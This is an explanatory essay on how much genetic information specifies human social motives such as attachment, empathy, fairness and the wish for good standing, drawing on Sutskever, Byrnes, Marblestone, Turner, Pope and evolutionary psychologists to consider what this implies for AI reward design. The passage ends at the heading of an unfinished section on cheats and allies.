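# How much genetic information specifies human social motives, and what this implies for reward design

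## What it means for a genome to specify a social motive

Human social motives are lasting tendencies to want closeness to other people, their welfare, their approval, or fair treatment. Nearly everyone develops such motives, but geneticists, neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about how much of them the genome supplies and how much each person learns. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have joined the dispute because many AI systems learn from a reward signal that engineers design, and parts of the human brain seem to learn from reward signals that evolution shaped. If a small amount of genetic information is enough to make most people care about one another, engineers could perhaps write an equally short specification for a machine. Whether that follows depends on what it means for a genome to specify a motive.

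### Sutskever's puzzle

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, said he knew of no good hypothesis for how a genome specifies the desire for good standing among other people. He found the desire for food that smells good easy to explain, because smell starts with a chemical and a genome could hold a recipe for connecting the smell sensor to dopamine neurons, brain cells that take part in reward. Social standing has no such sensor, so the brain has to piece together many bits of information to register what others think of someone. Sutskever still felt strongly that the desire for it is "baked in". He thought it had evolved fairly recently, and he noted that even people with serious mental and emotional problems tend to have it.

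Some cells in a taste bud carry receptors for sweet chemicals, and others carry receptors for bitter ones. *The Human Sweet Tooth* describes animal experiments in which cells that would normally sense sweetness make a bitter receptor instead. The animal then treats the bitter chemical that the receptor detects as though it were sweet. The liking comes from the cell's connections, and the receptor only determines which chemical triggers it.

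Smell in mice works in a roughly similar way. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines the posterolateral cortical amygdala, a small area that receives fibres from the smell system in a fixed spatial pattern. The researchers recorded from 345 neurons in 13 mice and found that the cells responded to particular odours without sorting them into pleasant and unpleasant. Yet the mice moved away when the researchers used light to activate the front of the area, and approached when they activated the back. The front and back send their fibres preferentially to different targets, which drive avoidance and attraction. So a genome can produce a liking for a smell largely by guiding fibres to the right targets.

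Sutskever's own guess extended this idea to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Neurons there connect mostly with their neighbours, so cells that handle speech, for example, sit together in one region, and the regions are in roughly the same place in everyone. He guessed that the genome marks a location in the cortex and that activity at those "GPS coordinates" counts as good. Patel objected that in people born blind another sense takes over the visual area, and he doubted that such people stop wanting others to like them. Sutskever agreed and offered what he considered a stronger counterargument. Some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and all the regions move into the remaining hemisphere. He concluded that the location is not fixed and that his guess was false.

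That argument is about where brain regions are located, but there is little evidence on whether people with one hemisphere keep their social motives. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat epilepsy when they were between 3 months and 20 years old. The four watched a short animated film in a brain scanner. In healthy people, the film engages one network that is active when viewers think about what others believe or want, and another that is active when they think about others' pain or hunger. Both networks were present and distinct in the remaining hemisphere of all four patients, and two patients rated their own empathy well above the norm. But the team had selected people with normal intelligence, and the four described difficulties in everyday social life, such as having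 few friends. Spezzaferri, Brown and Paul (2024), in *Emotion recognition and perception in simple and complex social contexts*, mention their earlier finding that adults who had undergone the surgery perceived emotions normally but did significantly worse at social perception. Kliemann and colleagues measured social understanding and self-reported empathy, but they did not measure the wish for good standing.

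The surgery is also weaker evidence against a genetic address than Sutskever took it to be. Most brain networks are roughly symmetrical, so if the genome marked the same spot on both sides, one would remain after the operation. Kliemann and colleagues looked for the two networks at standard coordinates mapped onto the remaining hemisphere, and found them there. But their results count against an address on the right side only, since three of the four patients had lost the right hemisphere, which many researchers had thought critical for social and emotional processing.

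A better objection is that an address is too coarse. Neurons that come to register admiration may sit among others that register contempt, and their arrangement depends on what a person has learned. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, but the innate circuits that help produce shame have no representation of "scientist" and cannot be wired in advance to the neurons that will come to represent one. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this a version of the grounding problem. Marblestone favours an answer from Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in which the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions and so ties new concepts to them.

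### What a genome encodes

*Genome*, a reference page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), defines a genome as the entire set of DNA instructions in a cell. DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, or letters, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Elsewhere, NHGRI gives the traditional definition of a gene as a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for making a particular protein or group of proteins.

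Nearly every cell in the body holds the same genome, so a neuron differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes it uses. Gene regulation is the control of when, where and how much a cell uses each gene (NHGRI, *Gene Regulation*). In a simple case, the bacterium *E. coli* switches on a set of genes for using the sugar lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, another sugar, is absent. In animals most regulation is graded and noisy, and the same proteins do different jobs in different parts of the embryo.

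Neurons pass signals mostly across junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in the strength of those synapses. Gene regulation gives different classes of neuron different molecules, some of which help guide growing fibres to the cells they connect with. A genome can therefore set up a connection between two kinds of cell before an animal has any experience, as in the taste circuit. But it cannot specify which connections will represent things a person learns about later, such as a colleague or a podcast.

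Researchers debate how a genome specifies an organism. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) review the usual metaphors. A blueprint fits badly because each of its parts corresponds to a part of the finished object, and DNA has no such map of the body. A program is closer, since development runs in steps, but the word suggests explicit instructions that a machine carries out in order. A recipe is better still, because the cook sets the conditions, the chemistry of baking produces the cake, and no two cakes come out the same. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a generative model, a kind of AI system that compresses many examples into a small set of numbers and can then produce new ones. In their analogy, evolution compresses information into the genome over many generations, and each embryo expands it. They leave the model's "data format" open, so the analogy does not yet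 give a count in bits.

Mitchell and Cheney point out that the genome does not hold enough information to give the number, position and type of every cell in the body. It does not have to, because it can take "all the relevant physics and chemistry as given" and only constrain how they play out. NHGRI's statement that a genome contains "all the information needed for an individual to develop and function" is therefore too strong if read literally. A fertilised egg also inherits proteins and other cell contents, and a child grows up among people who talk, feed and scold. The genome's specification of a social motive is the part of the motive's design that it adds to the physics, the egg's contents and the upbringing. That part only has to make the motive appear reliably, not describe any particular adult's version of it.

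The effects of genes also overlap. In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a canvas landscape that ropes pull into shape from below. Each rope is tied to a peg, which represents a gene. Many genes shape each valley, and each gene affects several parts of the landscape. On this picture, it makes little sense to search for "the gene for fairness", even if fairness has a large innate component.

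### Rewards, desires and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. The reward function is the rule that turns the agent's situation into that number. For a system that learns to play an Atari video game, the rule can be very simple, because the game already displays a score. Good standing has no displayed score to use as a reward, which is Sutskever's puzzle in engineering terms.

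Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, calls the description of the brain as a reinforcement learner "a bit of an oversimplification" but close enough. The comparison has some support. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that some dopamine neurons respond much like the "reward-prediction error" in reinforcement learning algorithms, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected. In the brain, the reward function is the innate circuits that produce such training signals. An innate drive is a motive whose core trigger and reward develop without learning.

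A reward is different from a desire. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explained the difference to Patel with the example of a spider. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, an innate circuit makes the person flinch, and the flinch counts as a negative reward. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to cause alarm. The innate circuit cannot understand that sentence, so the alarm depends on learning, which extends it to cases the circuit could never detect by itself. Learned desires work in the same way. A baby may find a warm face rewarding and later, as a schoolchild, want praise from one particular teacher.

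Considered values are a step further from the genome. These are the things a person endorses on reflection and often treats as part of who they are. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of someone who loves Disney princess films and ends up taking pride in an encyclopedic knowledge of them, because the love has become part of their self-image. People can also turn against a desire they still feel, as when someone who enjoys approval decides that honesty matters more. A short list of innate rewards could lead to very many considered values, and two people with the same innate rewards could end up with opposite ones.

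### Attachment, empathy and fairness

Attachment is a lasting tendency to seek closeness to particular people, feel distress when separated from them, and take comfort in their return. An infant's bond with a parent is the standard case. The parent's bond with the infant is also a social motive, but it could well depend on different brain circuits.

Empathy covers three things that can come apart:

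- feeling another person's distress, as when one baby's crying sets off another's;
- understanding that distress, which means knowing what the other person feels and why;
- wanting to relieve it, which psychologists often call empathic concern.

Wanting to relieve another person's distress is a social motive in the strict sense, but merely sharing or understanding that distress is not. Someone who shares a stranger's distress on a train may simply change seats, and a confidence trickster may use an understanding of a victim's feelings to do harm. The wish to relieve distress matters most to anyone who hopes to build a caring machine, but it is also harder to measure. The two networks that Kliemann and colleagues found in their patients respond to other people's thoughts and pain, which does not show whether the patients wanted to help.

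Fairness also needs to be divided into separate motives. A child who gets two sweets while another gets four may protest, and so may the child who gets four. Economists call the dislike of getting less "disadvantageous inequity aversion" and the dislike of getting more "advantageous inequity aversion." A child could object to getting less out of envy or a wish for more sweets, without caring about fairness, but objecting to getting more goes against the child's own gain. Evidence that animals or infants dislike getting less is therefore not evidence that they dislike getting more, and a genome might supply one dislike without the other.

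### Description length

Claims that a motive is "simple" or "complex" need a measure of complexity. One measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest description that can produce something. When the description is a computer program, computer scientists call this length Kolmogorov complexity and write it as K(*x*) for an object *x*.

Something long can have a short description if it has a pattern. A text of one million characters that repeats "ab" takes up 8 million bits at 8 bits per character, but the Python line `print("ab"*500000)` produces it in 18 characters, or 144 bits. A million characters typed at random would almost certainly have no such short description. The richness of adult social life therefore does not show that the genome must contain a great deal of information about it.

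However, the 144 bits are enough only for somebody who already has Python, which is itself a large piece of software. The figure is really a conditional description length: the number of bits still needed once something else is available. The notation is K(*x* | *y*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when *y* is given. For a brain *B* and a motive *M*, the costs add up, apart from a small correction:

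K(*B*, *M*) ≈ K(*B*) + K(*M* | *B*)

Specifying a whole brain with a social motive may take a lot of genetic information, while adding the motive to an otherwise specified brain may take little. The additional information is more relevant to reward design, because engineers who already have a capable learning system would only have to add the motive. Estimates of it should also take the normal human environment as given, because children acquire their motives among other people.

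The number of bits needed to specify a motive depends on what the description can assume. "Want other people to think well of you" is 38 characters long, about 300 bits, and any English speaker can understand it. The motive cannot be written into the genome in this form, because the brain has not yet learned what people or thoughts are when its innate circuits are built. A fair estimate has to count the bits needed to describe the motive using what is available at that stage, such as cell types, crude sensory cues and a learning process that will form concepts later. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. A working example shows that a certain number of bits is enough, but rarely that it is the minimum. Evolution does not search for the shortest description either, so the DNA that contributes to a motive may contain far more bits than the motive requires.

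### Innate, heritable and changeable

People often confuse three questions about a motive: how much of it is innate, how much people differ in it for genetic reasons, and how easily it changes.

Mitchell and Cheney distinguish the form of a species, such as what makes a cat different from a dog, from variation within the species. Most variation within a species reflects many genetic variants with tiny effects. Heritability concerns only this variation. It is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. Nearly all people are born with ten fingers, and most of those who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low even though genes direct the growth of fingers. Conversely, children differ in reading skill partly for genetic reasons, even though no child can read without learning to. If every human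 genome contained the same instructions for empathic concern, those instructions would contribute nothing to the heritability of empathic concern.

Experience can change innate responses, and the clearest cases again come from smell. Mice are normally attracted to trimethylamine, a chemical in their urine, but exposure to a higher concentration removes the attraction, according to *Acquisition of innate odor preference depends on spontaneous and experiential activities*. In the same study, exposing mice to a chemical from carnivore urine that rodents avoid changed their response to it. The exposure also altered the wiring behind this innate response, as the fibres of the sensory neurons that detect the chemical spread to different places.

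In other cases, the innate reaction may persist while behaviour changes. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* (Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues, 2024), thirsty mice looked for water at two ports, one with an attractive odour and one with an aversive odour. They preferred the attractive port until the researchers made water less likely there, then switched to the aversive one. Their final choices alone could suggest that they liked the aversive odour or had no innate preference. Similarly, when an adult ignores other people's approval or treats outsiders unfairly, the behaviour alone does not show whether the innate drive is missing, has weakened with experience, or is still present but overridden by something the person learned.

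## The view that a short list of innate rewards trains a general learner

Steve Byrnes and Adam Marblestone argue that the genome supplies a powerful general learner and a set of innate circuits that reward it. In their view, a person learns what colleagues, insults and reputations are, and the circuits make some of these things matter. Byrnes gives his fullest account of the social circuits in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that he calls a sketch. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also work on AI safety, hold a version with simpler innate rewards and a larger role for learning. All four have to address the grounding problem.

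### Why a genome cannot point to a learned concept

In 2022 Turner illustrated the problem with engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is during training, and its concept may well resemble a human one. But before training starts, the engineers cannot say which parts of the network will hold the concept, or in what form. They therefore cannot write a program in advance that reads the network's activity and counts the trees the AI believes in. Turner argued that a genome faces the same obstacle with a brain:

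1. A person's concept of death is probably in the cortex, where the fine connections probably start out random.
2. Experience therefore determines which neurons come to represent death, and these differ from person to person.
3. A genome can wire an innate circuit only to neurons that it can pick out in advance, for example by their position or type.
4. So the genome cannot build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.

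The same reasoning applies to thoughts about family, a cheating partner or someone of higher status, but not to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye have predictable positions, so a genome could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces, and the detector to reward.

Byrnes makes much the same argument in more anatomical detail. He thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly innate, and that most people may store their concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre. He doubts that the match extends to individual neurons, since small children have no such concept and some cultures might have two. Social motives depend on this finer level of detail. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a person hearing that Xiu finds them cute, or that Fang does. The two pieces of news contain the same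 kinds of information but can provoke very different feelings.

Turner's argument rules out only circuits that development wires directly to the neurons that will later hold a concept. It leaves open that evolution favoured people who avoid death, that people's social motives differ for genetic reasons, and that an innate circuit comes to respond to a concept through learning. Turner has also become less sure of his conclusion. During 2022 he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at between 3% and 8%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. If brain development does something similar, some concepts would form in roughly predictable places, though Turner knows of no clear sign that it does.

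Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that the same argument would imply that genes cannot build a heart or a retina. A genome does not need to scan a finished organ to build one. Genetic variants produce slightly different organs, and the variants whose organs work better spread. Miller added that nobody can fully trace how genes build a human hand, so our failure to imagine how they could build a fear of death is not evidence that they cannot. Turner and Pope replied that they agree about evolution but are asking about development, specifically what the selected genes build when selection favours people who avoid death.

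Their reply is sound, because hands and reactions to insults pose different problems. Chemical signals that are much the same in every embryo guide the cells of a hand into place, whereas neurons come to represent "my boss thinks I'm lazy" decades later, through one person's experiences. But Miller's objection does limit the conclusion, because Turner's argument shows that certain motives need an indirect route from the genome, and gives no reason to think that evolution found only a few such routes.

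Other critics suggested an indirect route: the genome could supply a few rough examples of a thing, and the brain could later attach a reaction to whichever neurons respond most strongly to them. Turner thought this was unlikely to explain much. Pope doubted that it would work for even moderately abstract concepts, noting that adults often have to tell children that death is bad. Byrnes's account develops a similar idea, with innate detectors in place of the examples.

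### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes's online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into two parts. According to the chapter *Two subsystems*, more than 90% of the brain's volume belongs to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but Byrnes thinks its output is useless at first and improves only as experience adjusts its connections. The rest is the steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, body temperature and hormones.

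The steering subsystem contains specific rules. One causes goosebumps when the body is cold. Another, which depends on a known group of neurons in the hypothalamus, responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes compares such rules to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles particular requirements, such as attaching an extra form to a California tax return. Some of the rules produce rewards, which shape what the learning subsystem learns. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to seek status largely because their learning subsystems, which are similar, receive different rewards, much as one algorithm can learn either chess or Go.

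The steering subsystem also needs senses of its own. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a diving bird, and a mouse must flee before learning anything about birds. The visual cortex may come to recognise such shapes, but the grounding problem prevents the genome from wiring the right cortical neurons to the escape circuit. Byrnes and Marblestone assign this detection to the superior colliculus, a structure in the upper brainstem that receives signals from the eyes and can analyse them with fixed circuits. These circuits would detect simple patterns of shape and motion, so a spider detector of this kind would also fire at centipedes and miss a motionless spider. In people, similar circuits may detect faces, which would fit with the attention newborns pay to them.

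Byrnes is not certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus. Some or all of them could be in the neighbouring parabigeminal nucleus, and he distrusts the methods of some studies on the question. The theory works with either location, because it only requires an innate detector somewhere outside the parts of the brain that learn.

A more general worry is that the division repeats the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian core acquired a limbic system and then a neocortex. That history is wrong because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes accepts this and argues that both of his subsystems are ancient. Fruit flies, for example, send smell signals both to a learning centre called the mushroom body and to a separate area called the lateral horn, which he assigns to the steering subsystem. But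 he thinks the learning subsystem grew more. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

Those percentages show that the regions expanded, but not that they start life without content, which Byrnes has to assume for his division of the brain. The grounding problem does not depend on so strong an assumption, because, as Turner notes, a concept could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex were partly prepared in advance.

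### How thought assessors work

Byrnes connects the two subsystems with thought assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate reaction, such as flinching, crying or laughing. Elsewhere he calls the basic component a short-term predictor. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* defines it as a circuit that learns to predict a signal arriving a short time later, such as a fraction of a second. It has an input from the learned concepts that are active at the moment, an output, and a "supervisor", which is the innate reaction itself. The difference between the last two drives the learning:

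error = supervisor − output

If a person flinches and the assessor did not predict it, the prediction error is positive, and the assessor strengthens its connections from the concepts that were active just before. It weakens connections that do not help predict flinches. Over time, the assessor comes to rely on the neurons that help predict flinching, wherever they are.

Imprinting in geese is a simple case. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and then follows it around. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of Byrnes's series, proposes the following mechanism:

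1. A crude innate detector in the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus fires when something roughly mother-like is in view.
2. The signal trains an assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment, so the assessor learns what this particular goose looks like.
3. When the critical period ends, the error signal drops to zero for good, and the assessor stops changing.
4. The assessor's output feeds a reward for staying close to the mother, and for plans that would bring the gosling closer to her.

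The genome does not have to specify what the mother looks like. The neurons that represent her can be anywhere in the learning subsystem, because the assessor's output runs along a connection the genome can lay down in advance. The mechanism would also explain why goslings without a mother will imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes offers it as a plausible design and says he has not read enough of the research on imprinting to know whether it is correct.

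Most assessors would keep learning throughout life. Their output can also trigger the reaction they predict, which is how a mere warning about a spider can cause alarm. But if a prediction of fear causes fear, the prediction comes true, so there is no error to correct and a mistaken fear never goes away. Innate circuits therefore have to overrule the assessors at times.

Byrnes illustrates this with a young child who meets an unfamiliar adult. Innate detectors register the adult, and the child reacts with fear unless the assessors predict comfort. The adult stays, brings out a toy and does nothing frightening. Other innate circuits then lower the fear, the assessors learn from the correction, and on the next visit the child relaxes. The child's reaction depends throughout on both a fixed cue and a learned prediction.

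An assessor could also learn the wrong association. For example, someone daydreaming about a holiday when a spider appears could come to fear holidays. Byrnes proposes that this does not happen because the innate reaction pulls attention to the spider, and the assessor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing.

No one has directly tested whether thought assessors link abstract social concepts to innate reactions. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that the theory is "far from validated in its details", and he told Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. The supporting evidence comes from simpler cases. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so one small brain can train many predictors separately. Songbirds are a closer match to the theory. A young bird memorises an older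 bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A reward can therefore depend on what the animal has learned and on the social setting. But a song is a sequence of sounds that a brain can compare note by note, and a colleague's respect has no equally definite form.

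Some critics think the grounding problem is less serious than Turner and Byrnes claim. Older brain circuits controlled hunger, mating and responses to danger long before animals had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, such as a racing heart, its concepts are linked to those circuits from the start. The thought of a threatening stranger with a weapon would bring on fear without a special mechanism to connect them. Turner asked for evidence that such links extend to abstract concepts.

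Byrnes agrees that the cortex predicts signals from the body, but he argues that this is not enough, because the cortex stores whatever patterns help it predict without labeling them. Something still has to turn those patterns into an output that a fixed circuit can use, and he gives that job to the assessors. Both sides think that learned predictions about the body connect concepts to instincts, but they disagree about whether the connection needs an extra component. Body signals also explain fear and hunger more easily than the wish for good standing, which has no sensor of its own.

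### How the brain might register another person's feelings

To reward someone for another person's happiness, the steering subsystem needs some sign that the other person is happy. Byrnes builds this sign from detectors and assessors. Innate detectors for faces, voices, gait and touch switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). An assessor can help switch on the same signal when someone thinks of a person who is absent.

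Other assessors have been learning from the person's own body. One of them takes the conscious sense of being stressed as its input and predicts physical arousal. This prediction becomes useful when the conspecific signal comes on; at other times it adds little, since people who feel stressed are usually aroused already. Byrnes proposes that the signal makes attention to one's own body lapse for a fraction of a second, so the cortex's model of feelings settles on whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about somebody else. If the thought is about Zoe and she looks stressed, the model represents stress and the assessor's output rises. The conspecific signal marks that output as information about Zoe.

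The assessor must not learn during these moments. Otherwise it would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress, because that stress poorly predicts the state of one's own body.

Byrnes calls the process a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, and it can lead to envy or malice as easily as to concern. Two other signals determine which. One tracks whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and the other tracks how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. In simplified form:

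reward ≈ friendliness × importance × perceived pleasure

Friendliness is negative for an enemy, and perceived pleasure is negative when the other person is suffering. A friend's pain therefore produces a negative reward, which motivates us to relieve that pain, while an enemy's pain is enjoyable. Byrnes doubts that the brain simply multiplies the two values, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

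The same circuit could also solve Sutskever's puzzle about good standing. Zoe's feelings affect someone most strongly when she makes eye contact, turns to face them or says "hey", and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about them. The circuit therefore tends to reward them when Zoe feels pleasure about them, so they come to want her to like or admire them without needing an innate detector for reputation. Byrnes predicts that people with weak arousal responses will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong cues such as eye contact will set off the circuit in them. He has not tested this prediction, but researchers could.

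The account has gaps where social motives are most important. Byrnes attributes the friend-or-enemy signal mostly to circuits he has not yet described, although he suggests that liking someone for any reason, such as a gift of food, may shift the signal towards friend. That signal largely determines whether a person cares about strangers or enjoys their misfortune. He also says that innate social circuits give rise to the sense of justice, but the circuits he works out in detail concern compassion, spite and the desires to be admired and feared. Those circuits do not fully explain why a child would object to getting more sweets than another child.

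Animal experiments support parts of the picture. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company, so the steering subsystem produces at least some social motives. Rats will free a companion from a restraint, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes points out that his circuit is not needed to explain this behavior, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

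He is confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, and fairly confident about the reading of other people's feelings. He calls the particular social circuits "much more new and speculative" and has already revised them. His earlier version relied on neural overlap, so that seeing a man take a punch in the stomach would activate some of the same neurons as being punched and send a weak signal by default. The current version adds the control of attention and learning. He also used to think that people want to be admired by those they admire, but now thinks the importance of the encounter matters more, because this seems to fit everyday experience better. Several quite different circuits could fit everyday experience, so a stronger test would be to find the brain's innate face detector, trace where its output goes and look there for neurons that behave like the conspecific signal.

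### From a baby's cues to an adult's shame

The history below illustrates how, on this account, the shame Marblestone feels before an admired scientist might develop. Nobody has followed these circuits in a growing child.

A baby sees a face turned towards her and hears a soft voice. Innate detectors draw her attention to both, while touch, warmth and food give her pleasure. On another day, a sharp voice startles her and she cries. The assessors in her brain begin to learn which faces and tones come before each reaction, and what her own distress feels like.

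By age two, she connects her father's frown with that feeling. When he frowns at her, the conspecific signal is on, he counts as a friend, and the moment seems important, so his displeasure produces a negative reward. She learns that drawing on the wall leads to it.

At school she learns concepts such as mistakes, cleverness and a teacher's opinion. Her assessors can use these as inputs, so a low mark on a page upsets her before the teacher has looked up. As an adult scientist, she knows whose judgement matters in her field. She makes an error in front of one of these people and sees them wince slightly. The innate circuits are the same ones that responded to her father's frown, but the inputs now include thirty years of learning.

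Eventually, a person can feel embarrassed just by imagining that someone they admire is listening. Marblestone told Patel that he would feel embarrassed at the thought of Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, hearing him describe LeCun's models badly. The embarrassment would also teach him to try not to repeat the mistake.

Laughter may develop in a similar way, and the evidence about its origin is better. Researchers have found circuits for laughter by tickling rats. Byrnes thinks these circuits respond to mild signs of danger when an animal is otherwise safe. In babies, tickling or peekaboo could provide those signs. Learning would then extend the reaction to jokes and awkward silences.

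A simpler explanation of shame is that a child with no social drives might learn to avoid disapproval because it often leads to punishment or lost help. Byrnes answers that children crave admiration from a very early age, even when it gains them nothing. Adults are similar. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. He adds that the desire seems to be universal across cultures, yet varies a lot between people and is almost absent in some psychopaths. He considers this pattern more typical of an innate drive than of a learned strategy.

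The point about useless admiration is the most persuasive, although a habit learned in early childhood could outlast its benefits. Variation between people is weak evidence, since people also differ greatly in what they have learned. The cases of psychopathy instead bear on whether intelligence automatically produces social motives. Byrnes reports that a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he got to know very well understood the world and themselves, but he thinks such people lack some of the usual social motives. If his impression is right, people can be intelligent without having those motives.

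### Crude rewards or intricate ones

On this view the genome can be small because it only has to specify the learner, the innate detectors and reactions, the connections for the assessors, and the rules that combine their signals into a reward. It does not have to describe scientists, teachers or bad talks. Marblestone told Patel that evolution only has to anticipate which variables will matter and supply rough ways of finding them. Once a brain has one assessor, others can follow the same design, so another motive may require little additional genetic information beyond a new detector and a new rule.

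Motives can also share circuits. If Byrnes is right, compassion, spite and the wish to be admired all come from one circuit, so counting the motives that people can name would overstate how many the genome has to specify.

The genome can leave out information that a normal childhood reliably provides. A crude detector is enough for a gosling because the large moving thing near a nest is almost always a goose. In the same way, a baby's face detector can help form an attachment because the faces she sees most often usually belong to people who look after her. A childhood that doesn't provide this information may produce different motives.

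Turner and Pope think the innate part can be very simple. Their "shard theory" describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After many such events the person has a "friendship shard", which favours similar choices in similar situations.

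Pope and Turner call the underlying reward circuitry "crude". Byrnes objects to the word because he thinks the circuitry is intricate, though still far simpler than the desires that develop from it. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and he thinks it changes with age, as when the sex drive increases at puberty. Marblestone agrees that evolution put a lot of detail into the rewards, citing the great variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

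They also differ over how learned concepts affect the reward. In the smile example, the reward can remain tied to something the person sees, while learned habits of thought maintain the friendship when nobody is smiling. In Byrnes's account, the assessors feed back into the reward itself, so just thinking about a friend's disappointment can be punishing. The songbird evidence shows that brains can compute rewards from learned material, so Byrnes's version is possible, but it doesn't show that human friendship works that way.

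The cruder version needs less genetic information but relies more on people having similar childhoods. Children born blind never see a smile or meet anyone's eyes, yet Pope himself notes that blind people are no less moral than others. If friendship grew only from the sight of smiling faces, these children should lack it. Even a crude list of rewards therefore has to include other cues, such as voices and touch, and each of them adds to what the genome must specify.

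## The views that much more, or much less, is innate

Byrnes, Turner and Pope disagree about how complex the innate rewards are, but all three rely mainly on general learning to explain social motives. Evolutionary psychologists think a general learner needs far more innate guidance, including separate mechanisms for dealing with relatives, mates, allies and cheats. Other researchers think Byrnes's list is already too long, because learning and culture could build most social motives from a few general drives.

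### The argument from adaptive problems

In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2013), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby start from the problems that affected how many descendants our hunter-gatherer ancestors left. These included sharing food among relatives, avoiding incest, choosing fertile mates, detecting alliances and cooperating with people who might cheat. Success means something different for each problem. A program good at choosing nutritious food would be hopeless at choosing a mate, and a program for either task wouldn't help someone decide how much to sacrifice for a brother. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that each problem with its own standard of success needs at least one specialised component. They accept that the mind also has some fairly general ways of learning, but think these would be useless without the specialised components.

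Geoffrey Miller thinks a general learner could not work out the standards for choosing a mate by itself, because it would have nothing reliable to learn from. The choice affects how many grandchildren a person has, but that result arrives decades later and depends on many other things. Innate rewards therefore have to stand in for that result.

Miller illustrates the point with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each simulated creature had two small neural networks. An action network turned what the creature saw into movements and changed as the creature learned. An evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, rated each situation as good or bad, and these ratings trained the action network. Nothing in the environment labelled food as good or carnivores as bad. Most creatures in the first generations had poor evaluation networks, so learning only made them better at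 useless or fatal behaviour. Selection improved the evaluation networks over many generations, and learning then became an advantage.

Miller thinks real animals make many separate evaluations, which often conflict. For example, a gazelle wants to eat the green shoots but also to get away from the lion watching it. He compares the mind to a skeleton, which has 206 bones and no all-purpose bone. The comparison doesn't prove his view, since the body also has organs that do many jobs, such as the liver.

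The argument from adaptive problems convincingly shows that innate circuits must supply some standard of success, but it does not settle how many. Byrnes also relies on innate rewards, yet he derives compassion, spite and the wish to be admired from one circuit. Adaptive problems also don't always lead to adaptations. In *Incest Isn't Taboo in Nature*, Wilcox reports on a meta-analysis of experimental studies that found that most animals do not avoid mating with close relatives, although biologists had long believed they did.

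People can have many adaptations without the genome describing an adult mind in detail. Miller credits Cosmides and Tooby with pointing out, in the late 1980s, that genomes can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Every child will see things fall, so the genome need not contain everything about gravity that an adult knows. Byrnes's account of the gosling also relies on the environment to supply information that the genome leaves out. Miller hesitates to call this process "learning", because he thinks the label discourages people from asking what a mechanism evolved to do.

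### Cheats and allies

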